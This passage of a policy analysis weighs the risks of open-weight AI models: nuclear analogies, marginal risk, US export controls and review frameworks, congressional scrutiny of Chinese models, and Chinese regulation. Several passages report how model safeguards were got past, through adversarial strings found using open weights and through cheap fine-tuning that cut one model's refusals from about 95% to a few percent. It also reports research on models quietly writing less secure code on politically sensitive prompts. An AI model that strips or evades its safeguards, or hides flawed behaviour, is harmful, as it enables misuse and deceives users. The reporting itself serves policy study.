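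This difference makes publication look worse, but it also makes nonproliferation look harder to achieve. Inspectors can still monitor nuclear material after the technology has spread. A published model has no comparable material to monitor, so nearly all control has to come before release.

Chips are the closest thing to a scarce material. Running Kimi K3 requires institutional equipment, and Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk of misuse from the largest open models is concentrated among well-resourced actors. But chips are an imperfect barrier because they have many ordinary uses, running a model does not use them up, and customers can rent them by the hour. The computing needed for a given level of ability also falls quickly. Seger and colleagues cite an estimate that it cost at least $4.6 million to train GPT-3 in 2020 and about $450,000 to train an equally powerful model in September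 2022. A model that only institutions can run today may have a much smaller equivalent in a few years.

Nuclear technology has peaceful uses, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty promises help with them to countries that forgo nuclear weapons. That bargain works partly because engineers can separate the peaceful and military uses to some degree. Most power stations use fuel enriched to between 3% and 5%, while weapons designers want about 90%. A language model has no such separation, since the same weights that help a doctor understand a virus may help someone else modify it. The nearest equivalent to low-enriched fuel would be a model whose developer had filtered dangerous knowledge out of its training data.

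The comparison also exaggerates what a model does. An attacker who gets biological advice from a model still needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill, so published weights are more like a published bomb design than a stolen bomb. Governments can still control the later steps, for example by having companies that make DNA to order screen the orders they receive. But a capable model can carry out much of a cyberattack itself, so there may be no later step to control. "Proliferation" describes that case better, even though most cyberattacks do far less damage than a weapon of mass destruction.

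*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the literature, adds two more differences: AI progresses much faster, and private companies lead it, whereas states controlled nuclear research from the start. The review concludes that researchers can still learn from the comparison even when a nuclear policy would fail for AI. Hedlin, for instance, thinks the United States could share with China methods for making open models safer, just as it shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union and later Russia.

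### Compared with what?

The most influential theoretical reply came from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They asked how much an open model adds to the danger that people already face. They defined marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond that from closed models or older technologies, such as web search. In other words:

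marginal risk of a release = risk if the developer publishes − risk if the developer does not

An open model that correctly describes a pathogen that could cause a pandemic adds very little risk if the same account is on Wikipedia. To work out what a release adds, Kapoor and colleagues propose that a researcher first name the threat and the likely attacker, then describe the existing risk and defences. The researcher then looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily people could build new defences, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

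Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier misuse studies against these steps and found six incomplete. They also assessed two cases themselves. They judged that the models of early 2024 added little risk through automated searches for software flaws. For fake sexual images of real people, they found considerable added risk and real victims. They thought it was too late to stop the image models from spreading, because many of them can run on a phone or laptop.

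Kapoor and colleagues found that the evidence was insufficient, but supporters of open models sometimes cite this work as if it had shown that open models are safe. The researchers acknowledged that their method doesn't weigh risks against benefits and can't cover threats that no one has thought of. They also did not consider scenarios in which AI systems take over.

Both camps have since largely accepted that openness should be judged by marginal risk. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted a high-level consensus on this point. The camps still disagree about which baseline to compare a release against.

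One problem is that each release changes the baseline for the next. Suppose ten models are released in turn, and each adds a tenth of a percentage point to the yearly chance of a terrible attack. Each model looks acceptable compared with its predecessor, but together they add a full percentage point. The 2026 report and Tse and colleagues both warn about this effect. OpenAI's tests of GPT-OSS-120b before its release in August 2025, described in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), provide a hint of it. The model did about as well as other leading open models on practical questions about dangerous biology, so it seemed to add little. But by then the best models, open and closed, were within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. A developer can avoid this problem by also comparing each release with what was available on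 a fixed date in the past.

Closed models also carry risks. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites tests in which skilled attackers given ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time. This makes the difference in safety between closed and open models smaller, but closed models retain an advantage because a provider can notice repeated attempts and suspend the account.

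Remler wants governments to measure risk in absolute terms. In his view, a Chinese system that can run a cyber campaign on its own threatens Americans whether or not an American system is better. This is the right measure for someone defending a power grid, but it is incomplete for someone deciding whether to publish a model, because it does not separate the danger the release would cause from the danger that exists anyway.

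Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, applies similar logic to whole countries, arguing that once capable models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to keep comparable abilities from malicious people elsewhere (reported by Hall in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*). This is a good objection to restraint by one country alone after the ability has spread, but a weaker one before then. If a leading developer withholds a dangerous model, the public will not have comparable weights until a second developer catches up and decides to publish. That may take only months, but people can use the time to repair software or prepare other defences. Withholding often gains only a delay, which is another reason to take the phrase "at least not initially" seriously.

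### Power in a few companies

If developers keep the most capable models closed, a few companies will decide who may use them and for what. The signatories of the industry letter, like Stoica, warn that this creates single points of failure and leaves critical technology in the hands of a few providers. Kapoor and colleagues add that the developer of a closed model decides alone what counts as acceptable behaviour, and that when many people rely on one model, a single flaw can affect them all. They compare the risk of a shared flaw to Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks that put a large share of the world's computers at risk because so many had similar chips.

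Defenders of the proliferation argument can reply that their rule would cover only a few models and would not affect competition among the rest. This is true but doesn't fully answer the objection, since those few models are probably the ones that confer the most power. A better reply is that publishing weights distributes less power than it seems to. Kapoor and colleagues themselves doubt that open models will do much to reduce concentration among chipmakers and the computing providers whose machines the largest models need.

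Seger and colleagues would address companies' power more directly, through democratic oversight of AI companies and wider participation in their decisions, without giving the weights to everyone. But these measures need governments that are willing to act, and some people think an AI company under close government control would be worse than one without it. Amodei also fears concentrated power, but his concern is authoritarian states having better AI than the United States. He thinks open weights are irrelevant to that danger, because a government could train its most dangerous model in secret.

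Weights that developers withhold may also be stolen. The 2026 report warned that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers, although no theft of weights had been publicly confirmed by December 2025. If a hostile state steals a closed model, the public has all the disadvantages of concentrated control but only part of the protection that withholding offers. Anyone who wants developers to withhold a model should therefore also want them to guard it much better.

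Measuring misuse cannot settle this objection, because the dispute is over how to weigh one kind of danger against another. The objection is stronger against permanent secrecy than against a delay of several months. But if each new generation of models crosses the threshold before the last one has become safe to publish, the best models at any given time would always be withheld, even if each delay was meant to be temporary.

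### Inspection from outside

Researchers with the weights can probe a model's internal workings, and others can repeat their experiments because the copy will not change. Closed developers retire old models and add filters that can block legitimate research. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that some companies give special access to researchers who work on defence, but that academics who study attacks find such access much harder to get. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to all the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

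The industry letter goes further and compares open models to open-source software, where many people find flaws and everyone benefits from the fixes. Seger and colleagues had already questioned this comparison in 2023. A programmer who finds a flaw in ordinary software can often write a fix, and most users will install it. Flaws in a model take longer to investigate, often have no simple fix, and remain in every copy that isn't updated.

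Inspecting open weights also helps attackers. Seger and colleagues cite an example in which researchers used the weights of two small open models to find strings of characters that made the models comply with harmful requests. The same strings worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It counts in favour of openness that outsiders with weights found a real weakness in closed products, but anyone else could have found it the same way and kept it secret.

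If a model is already dangerous, public inspection comes too late, because the weights are already public by the time outsiders find the problem. Their findings can only improve later models. Vetted researchers with full access before release could find the same problem while the developer can still act on it. However, the developer usually chooses these researchers and may not choose its critics. An independent body could choose them instead. Less capable open models would remain available for much of the research that does not need the newest system.

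### A threshold that applies to every country

The proliferation argument applies only to dangerous models, so it supports limiting what a published model can do rather than banning open weights altogether. *Beyond the Binary* proposes separating "advanced" open-weight models from the rest, because even the ten most downloaded differ greatly in capability and risk. Sacks wrote in August that Amodei "believes frontier AI is too powerful to distribute", according to Fortune (2026). Amodei's position in his post is narrower, as he would make release depend on tests.

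The limit should probably be lower for open models than for closed ones, because the developer's filters and account checks no longer reduce the risk once the weights are public. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to judge an open model by the most that a well-resourced group could get out of it through fine-tuning, rather than by how it behaves at release.

Seger and colleagues avoided the word "frontier" when they defined the models that worried them. A model that can help build a weapon is still dangerous after a better model appears, so a rule that covers only the current frontier would eventually stop applying to it. Better defences are a sounder reason than newer models to relax the limit. Tse and colleagues write that the same model can be above or below the threshold depending on how well a society can withstand misuse.

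Open weights pose a problem for international policy because publishing them makes them available in every country on the same day. A model might be tolerable for a country with well-funded hospitals and good cybersecurity but dangerous for one without them. The Chinese government says poorer countries have the most to gain from free models, but many of those countries are also the least prepared for an attack. It isn't obvious who should weigh the benefits and risks on their behalf.

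The premises apply to models from any country. Amodei writes that it does not matter whether open weights come from China or anywhere else. Remler, by contrast, attributes the most significant risks, including propaganda, espionage and dependence on Chinese suppliers, to China's political system. Those may be good reasons to distrust Chinese models, but several of them apply equally to a closed Chinese service. One way to tell the two arguments apart is to imagine that a French company had published the same weights. The objections about China would disappear, but the objection that a criminal could use the model to attack a hospital would remain.

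## How US policy came to favour American open models and distrust Chinese ones

The US government first asked how dangerous open weights were, and only later focused on the developer's nationality. In October 2023, President Biden ordered a study of powerful models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, carried it out. In July 2024, NTIA (2024) advised the government to watch for risks but not to restrict the weights of existing systems.

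The agency had considered three policies: restricting weights, promoting openness, and monitoring models while keeping the ability to respond. NTIA chose monitoring because it thought the evidence was too thin either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised against restrictions "at this time", but officials would collect and evaluate evidence about open models and could later restrict access to some of them.

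In 2024 this position was close to the proliferation view, whose supporters mostly accepted that the models of the time were not extremely dangerous. But nobody can withdraw weights once they are published, so evidence of harm from one model would only help officials restrict later ones.

### The publication exemption

Export control is Washington's main legal means of limiting the spread of sensitive technology. The Commerce Department keeps a list of controlled items, and companies need a licence to send them to certain countries. The department's regulations exempt most software and technology that someone has made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". This publication exemption is much older than today's AI and protects scientific journals, among other things. A company may need a licence to send an unpublished design abroad, but not to send the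 same design once anyone can read it in a library.

In January 2025, in the last days of Biden's term, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule was mainly about chips, but it also put model weights on the control list for the first time. Developers would have needed a licence to send a model's weights to most countries if the model was closed and its training had taken at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Published weights stayed exempt because Commerce judged that, for the time being, their economic and social benefits outweighed their risks.

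The rule also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, since there was little point in guarding a model when foreigners could download a better one. Each stronger open model would therefore have exempted more closed models from US export controls, even if a Chinese company had released it.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. The Commerce Department said the rule "would have stifled American innovation", as Just Security reports. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the withdrawal removed the control-list entry that would have covered model weights. The withdrawal did not affect open weights, which Biden's officials had already chosen not to control.

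### The AI Action Plan

The two administrations differed more in their reasons. The Trump White House wrote in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 that the country needed "leading open models founded on American values". Its practical reasons were that start-ups can use open models without depending on a closed provider, companies and governments can use them with data too sensitive to send to a vendor, and academics need the weights for rigorous experiments. It added that open models had "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in parts of business and research.

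These reasons are very close to Beijing's. The Chinese argument from resilience includes the same point about sensitive data, and Zhang and Xu also hope that open models will spread their country's standards. Each government thinks the world would be better off building on open models from its own country.

The White House wrote that the choice between an open and a closed release was "fundamentally up to the developer" and that the government should create a supportive environment, for example by helping start-ups and academics get computing power. It did not commit to making any models itself. Unlike NTIA, it did not warn in its passage on open models that dangerous abilities might later justify restrictions. Elsewhere in the plan, it told the Commerce Department to test Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points. The plan therefore combined support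 for American open models with suspicion of Chinese ones a year before the disputes of summer 2026.

### Voluntary review and a compulsory ban

The government turned its attention to closed models in April 2026, when Anthropic announced a model called Mythos with unusually strong hacking abilities. President Trump first delayed an executive order on reporting advanced models, saying he did not want to threaten America's lead over China. A few weeks later he signed a slimmer version that explicitly barred mandatory licensing, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

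The order of 2 June called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to certain models up to 30 days before release. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, would decide which models the framework covered, and that the tests behind that decision could be classified. Trump also told the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. The computer-crime laws apply equally whether an attacker uses an open or a closed model.

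On 12 June, ten days after the order, Commerce banned foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban covered foreign employees of American companies and cyber defenders in partner countries. Anthropic suspended both models for all users the next day. Commerce allowed a limited release of Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Both models were available again on 1 July.

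The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, thinks the ban turned the voluntary framework into "de facto licensing". A company that has seen the Commerce Department shut down a rival's best products has a strong reason to volunteer. But this pressure works only on providers of closed models.

### What the law can reach

The June ban is consistent with the common claim that Washington has no legal tool against published weights, because Commerce was controlling access to a service. The weights of closed models typically stay on servers in the United States, and only access to their abilities crosses the border, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain*.

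Even for a closed model, the legal basis was shaky. According to Lawfare, a website on national security law, this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. Commerce acted without ordinary rulemaking, through a tool it had previously used to block sales of advanced chips to China. It could not rely on a control-list entry for model weights because the administration had withdrawn the rule that created one.

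One alternative theory rests on the American rule on "deemed exports", under which showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. A model might write something that counts as controlled technology, so one could argue that letting a foreigner use the model is an export. The Harvard Law Review essay finds this argument weak because the outputs do not exist when the foreigner gets access, and Commerce has said that potential access to technology is not a release. Anthropic's compliance brought the ban into effect quickly but did not settle whether the ban was lawful.

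As long as the publication exemption applies, a person does not need an export licence to send a copy of a model with published weights abroad. Export control is also the wrong kind of law for restricting Chinese models, because it covers what leaves the United States or reaches foreigners there and does little to restrict what Americans may download from abroad.

However, the exemption is a regulation, so Commerce can narrow it. The department already controls some published encryption software unless its publisher meets extra conditions. Since 2020 it has also controlled the online posting of ready-to-use computer files for making the main parts of guns. Officials could write a similar exception for the weights of especially dangerous models. They might also order an American company not to publish a particular model, but the company could argue that the current rules exempt publication,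 and a court would probably have to decide.

Washington has no good legal tool for getting weights back once they are published, but it has at least one possible tool for stopping an American release. It also has several ways to discourage American companies from using a model that is already public.

### The exemption in the August framework

The administration presented its finished framework to leading AI companies at the White House on 4 August but declined to publish it. Outsiders know about it mostly from people who attended or heard about the meetings. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), a "covered frontier model" must be closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The officials did not clearly define the last two conditions. During the 30-day review, the developer would limit its own employees' access to the model, keep it in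 a high-security environment and log who used it.

Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026) and *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) are among several independent news reports that the framework excludes open models. Axios adds that, under an explicit clause, nothing in the framework restricts open models after their release. The exclusion also covers Chinese open models, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Guancha's *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (2026). This is a limited concession to China, because the framework depends on American companies wanting the government's goodwill, and nobody expected the Chinese developer Moonshot to submit its next model to the NSA.

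The exemption may not be permanent. Administration officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering whether to include open models, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). Drawing on American press reports, China's state news agency Xinhua wrote in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that open-weight models might have to undergo review if they later achieved a breakthrough in capability. No report has described a specific score or ability that would end the exemption, and there is no public evidence that a jump in capability would end it automatically.

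Seeing more of the text could settle this, but the government is resisting disclosure. In a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit, it said that all 60 pages of records it had found were exempt from release, including a seven-page version of the framework dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

The exemption is backwards as a measure against proliferation, because it leaves out open models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released, while the government reviews closed models that providers can still withdraw. The practical effect is probably small for now, because the leading open models trail comparable closed ones by a few months and might not count as state of the art anyway. But an open model that falls outside the framework because it is no longer at the frontier could still have the capabilities that worried officials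 in April.

The administration had other reasons for leaving open models out. According to Guancha, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that the government wanted to support an American open-source ecosystem and that rigid regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours of any rulemaking ending. Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang had met Trump and two cabinet secretaries the week before the meeting, though Mitchell does not report that this changed the policy. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that officials seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of competition from Chinese AI models".

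### The case against Chinese open models

Two committees of the House of Representatives have made the fullest official case for treating Chinese models differently. Their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino of Homeland Security and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, opened an investigation in April 2026. They asked the American companies Airbnb, DoorDash, which makes deliveries, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, about their use of Chinese models. In *Beijing's AI Playbook*, published on 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee warned, as Sharma does, that Chinese AI was following the path of Huawei's telecoms equipment, which spread before Washington understood the danger.

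The investigation found that some companies have built these models deeply into their products. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen to run an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash told the committees that it had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families with computing and operating costs of at least $5,000 each. Anysphere built Composer 2, then its main in-house model in Cursor, on a base model from Moonshot. According to Bot Mutiny, the public learned of this only after an independent developer identified the base model.

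The same companies' answers weaken the comparison with Huawei, whose equipment rural phone companies could not replace quickly. DoorDash said that replacing one model, embedded in a larger system, could take up to six months, but that it could switch most of its other uses almost immediately. Neither DoorDash nor Airbnb had paid a Chinese developer. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs its Qwen models on servers in the United States, and the committees accept that American hosting substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China.

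The committees' point about tracing models is stronger. Companies can download a model, alter and rename it, and sell it as part of a product. Buyers may then be using Chinese weights without knowing it. Spending figures do not help to trace these models, because downloading them is free.

#### Distillation

Much of the official anger is about Chinese developers' use of distillation, in which a developer sends large numbers of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. On 8 September, the NSA and two other security agencies accused six leading Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. The White House's science director had said in July that Moonshot might have run a covert platform to do this, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar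 Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026).

Distillation would be a grievance even if the Chinese companies kept their models closed, because it copies an American company's work, often in breach of its terms of service. It does not make Airbnb's customers any less safe. But when a Chinese developer publishes its model, any ability it extracted from a closed American model becomes available to everyone. This makes the loss harder to contain and would defeat part of the purpose of keeping the American model closed.

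The committees concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities taken from American models, though it is hard to say how much. They also cite a Forbes report that American data-labelling companies earn about $500 million a year selling training data to Chinese labs, so some of the American help is ordinary commerce.

#### Censorship and hidden behaviour

Chinese developers have to follow their government's content rules, and some of the effects of those rules are in their models' weights. A CNAS (2026) study warns that widely used Chinese systems spread party ideology and security flaws even without further action from Beijing. The House committees cite research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned a politically sensitive topic. An American programmer might never notice the flaws, because the code would still run.

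The most convincing argument for treating country of origin as a risk in its own right is that hosting a model in the United States doesn't change what it learned in training. Fine-tuning can remove many refusals to discuss Chinese politics, but a company can't remove a flaw it hasn't found, and ordinary tests may miss one that appears only in unusual circumstances. The results so far do not prove that anyone planted the flaws deliberately. They could plausibly be an unintended effect of training a model to avoid certain subjects.

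#### Cyberattacks

The committees also warn about criminals and hackers. They report an American developer's finding that the newest open model from Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, could build complete cyber exploits on its own at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. According to Bot Mutiny, testers reduced the Z.ai model's refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400.

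This finding is serious, but it would apply equally to an American open model with the same abilities. The committees nevertheless recommend an American open-weight initiative. If that initiative produced models as capable as the best Chinese ones, they would pose the same cyber risk unless their developers found better safeguards.

The arguments against Chinese models therefore depend on their origin to very different degrees.

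| Complaint | Depends on Chinese origin? | Effect of running the model in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| User data may reach China | Yes | Largely removes the problem |
| The weights contain censorship or hidden flaws | Mostly | None, though fine-tuning can remove some of it |
| Companies come to rely on the supplier's next release | Partly, since any foreign supplier could stop | None |
| The developer copied American models | No, but Washington's accusations concern Chinese developers | None |
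| Criminals can remove the safeguards | No | None |

### Bans and labels

The House committees made 12 recommendations. They want to keep Chinese models out of federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with narrow waivers for the federal ban. They also recommend a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", which lists an AI product's components (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

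A federal ban is the easiest of these to justify. The government is entitled to be careful about what it buys, and a hidden flaw in a defence contractor's software could do more damage than one in a restaurant app. Labels would help with the Cursor problem because customers could see which base model a product used and decide whether to worry. Labels depend on honest reporting throughout the supply chain, although researchers can sometimes recognise a base model from its behaviour, as the developer who examined Composer 2 did.

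Neither measure would make Chinese weights unavailable, but the executive branch has considered going further. In 2025 it discussed an order letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breaches. This would probably have effectively banned many companies from hosting them, because nobody can guarantee that a large model has no hidden flaws.

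Officials have also considered adding Chinese developers to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which Americans may not export certain goods without a licence. Being listed mainly hurts a developer by making it harder to get chips, and doesn't stop Americans from downloading its models. Zhipu was already on the list when it released the model that alarmed the committees, and the weights were still publicly available. Axios, however, describes listing as effectively cutting off American access to the models.

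### Replies from companies, lawyers and think tanks

Most of the American technology industry opposes restrictions on open weights. In the July letter that Microsoft published, the signatories wrote that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but that banning them is the wrong response. They asked for computing power for start-ups and researchers, shared datasets and evaluation tools, and targeted laws against unlawful extraction from closed models. They also defended distillation as an ordinary way to improve and test models. DoorDash signed the letter, and the House chairmen asked it about its Chinese models the following week.

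The letter discusses American leadership but never mentions China. This probably made it easier to bring together signatories who use Chinese models and others who compete with them. It also means the letter defends open weights in general better than it defends Chinese ones, because a reader could accept every argument in it and still support a ban on Chinese models in federal systems.

Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that if domestic rules penalised open models, closed ones would gain an advantage at home and other countries would take the lead in open models. This is a good objection to a rule that applies only to American developers. It is weaker against a rule that also restricts which models American companies may use, but that rule would leave DoorDash and Airbnb with fewer and more expensive options.

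#### First Amendment obstacles

A ban on publishing or downloading weights would also face a constitutional challenge. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Lawyers disagree about whether this reasoning extends to weights. Developers publish weights in files, as they do source code, but nobody writes weights by hand or can read them as an explanation of anything. One can reasonably argue that the First Amendment protects the code and research paper behind a model but not the weights.

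If a court treated weights as speech, the outcome would depend largely on the government's reason for the restriction. A rule aimed at what a model can do, such as building cyber exploits, might count as content-neutral. The government would then have to show that the rule served an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. A rule against models that repeat Communist Party views would face a far stricter test. The censorship argument may have the most political appeal, but it would therefore be among the hardest to defend as grounds for a general ban.

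A model's foreign origin would not necessarily help the government either. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans write to the post office before they could receive foreign communist propaganda. The ruling protected the Americans who wanted to read it. Someone who wants to download Qwen could make a similar argument, although a court might well treat a large piece of working software differently from a magazine.

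A federal purchasing ban mostly avoids these problems, because the government is choosing only its own software. Commerce has less room to impose a wider ban, because courts increasingly expect Congress to clearly authorise decisions of great economic importance, and Congress passed the export-control laws before anyone was publishing models like Kimi K3.

#### A trade for older models

*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, an October 2026 proposal from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, seeks to increase the supply of American open-weight models. The leading labs are asking Congress for an antitrust "safe harbor" that would let them cooperate against distillation and other threats without being accused of acting as a cartel. Under the proposal, a lab would receive this protection in return for committing to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on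 a predictable schedule. Each version would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation.

The proposal starts from the sensible premise that developers choose Chinese models partly because American releases are too irregular to plan around. Regular releases would also let many hosting companies compete to serve the same model, which would push its price towards the cost of the computing.

The proposal is stricter on safety than the August framework because an independent evaluator would examine an open model before its release. However, a lab would have to want the antitrust protection enough to give up some of its advantage. The lab might also meet the schedule with models too weak to compete with Kimi K3. A model that failed the evaluation would be a harder problem. Withholding it would be the right decision under the proposal, but American developers would again need another model,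 perhaps a Chinese one that had passed no such test.

### The bills in Congress

Congress has so far treated open weights mainly as a matter of competition with China. The most direct measure is the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which a House subcommittee approved on 1 September. It would have the Commerce Department identify and address barriers to the use of American open models and publish assessments of leading models from foreign adversaries. The assessments would cover data security, censorship, safeguards against misuse, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*, 2026).

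The bill's definition of a "qualified" open model excludes models from adversary countries or entities they control. The Commerce Department would compare the cost, adoption, capabilities and performance of qualified models with those of the adversary-linked ones, but the bill requires it to assess the risks of only the adversary-linked models. This is a strange way to study biological or cyber misuse, because officials could learn a great deal about whether a Chinese model helps someone misuse a pathogen and have no comparable finding for an American one.

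*Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, called the bill a sign of "deep-seated anxiety" about China's rise in open-source AI. The bill's supporters do little to hide that motive. But publishing tests of popular models would help buyers whatever the motive, and would help them more if Congress extended the tests to American releases.

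Two other bills cover different sets of models. The U.S. Congress' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) is meant to stop foreign adversaries from extracting technical features of closed, American-owned models. Open American models need no such protection because their publishers have already released the weights. The No Adversarial AI Act, which Moolenaar introduced in 2025 with the Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi, would bar federal agencies from buying or using AI from companies tied to foreign adversaries without special approval, according to MeriTalk. It would apply to both closed services and downloaded weights.

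The larger proposals on frontier AI could eventually matter more. In December, the publication Transformer described three: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None is law, and their effect on open weights depends on whether their definitions cover models that a developer plans to publish. If they do, the MONITOR Act's requirement of approval before release would reverse the August exemption. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That would be especially risky for a company that publishes weights, since it has no control over the copies.

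### A partial embrace

Washington's support for open models depends on who makes them. The administration exempts American open models from review and has considered making companies liable for hosting Chinese ones. This is consistent if the aim is for the world to use American technology, but it is incomplete as a policy against misuse, since criminals can choose whichever model works best.

The government's support is also limited. So far it has mostly refrained from restricting American developers and encouraged them to publish their models, but it has not ensured that they will. In the independent ranking that the House committees reviewed, the highest American open model was tenth, behind six Chinese ones. The best American models remain closed because their owners prefer to sell access, and an exemption from review does little to change that.

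So far, US officials have been able to promote American open models fairly comfortably because the models that worry them most are closed. If an American company prepared to publish the weights of a model with the abilities that led Commerce to restrict Mythos 5, the administration would have to decide whether it still regarded the release as "fundamentally up to the developer".

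## The limits China places on open release

The Chinese government also supports open models but worries about the most capable ones, and its regulators published some of those concerns before the American disputes of summer 2026. In September 2025, two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful internet regulator, released version 2.0 of the *AI Safety Governance Framework*. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls it the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models.

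The framework names two risks specific to open models. A defect in a published base model can pass to the models that people build on it and cause more trouble as it spreads. Open base models also make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". The framework also discusses dangers that any capable model might pose. Terrorists could learn about nuclear, biological, chemical or missile weapons from an AI system, and people could lose control of advanced AI.

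The proposed remedies were less substantial. For open models, the drafters asked only for better assessment of how flaws spread from base models, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. Such assessments would help a company that builds on a flawed model, but would do nothing about a criminal who retrains a sound one. Among the framework's general remedies, keeping weapons data out of training would still help after a model is published, but using "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" in extreme situations would not.

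The drafters also proposed grading AI systems by their intelligence and by the nature and scale of their use. These grades are hard to apply to published models because a developer can test how capable a model is before release but can't know who will download it or what they will do with it.

The framework isn't binding, but Chinese regulators tend to turn such documents into technical standards quickly. TC260, the standards body that helped release it, had drafted a list of standards within four months of the first version. Ten days after version 2.0 appeared, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading risk. Alibaba and Huawei were among the framework's contributors, so they had probably seen the concerns about open models before regulators asked them to act.

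### Meetings with the companies

By the following summer, Chinese open models were much stronger. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had become the first Chinese language model to rank among the top three in the world on leading benchmarks, according to Shen (2026) in the South China Morning Post. Mark Witzke, a technology policy researcher at the University of California San Diego, told Shen that China might decide, as the United States had with Anthropic's Mythos, that some models were too dangerous to release, "especially in open form".

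The Commerce Ministry was already discussing limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), Reuters reported in July that officials had raised the possibility of restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Officials also suggested treating leaks or theft of AI technology as offences under the National Security Law, according to Cheung and Wang. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* adds that the talks began in June, involved the state planning agency and covered both open and closed models.

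Later in July, the Financial Times reported consultations on training data and chip designs as well, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026).

These topics suggest that officials were concerned about more than misuse. The developer of a closed model can already cut off a foreign customer who misuses it, so restricting access for all foreigners makes more sense if the aim is to keep a valuable technology at home. Leaks and theft matter both for preventing misuse and for keeping the technology at home, because a criminal group or a rival government could use a stolen model.

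The talks did not stop the most important open release of the summer. Moonshot uploaded the full weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule. Either officials had decided the model was acceptable or they weren't ready to intervene.

### What the scholars proposed

Chinese legal scholars had already been working on a compromise, usually called "tiered governance" (分级管理). Chen Bing of Nankai University presented one version in May 2026 at the Supreme People's Court roundtable where Gu Lingyun also spoke. As Cheung and Wang describe it, Chen would divide open-source technology into three tiers:

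- Developers of basic and general-purpose technology would file a record with the authorities.
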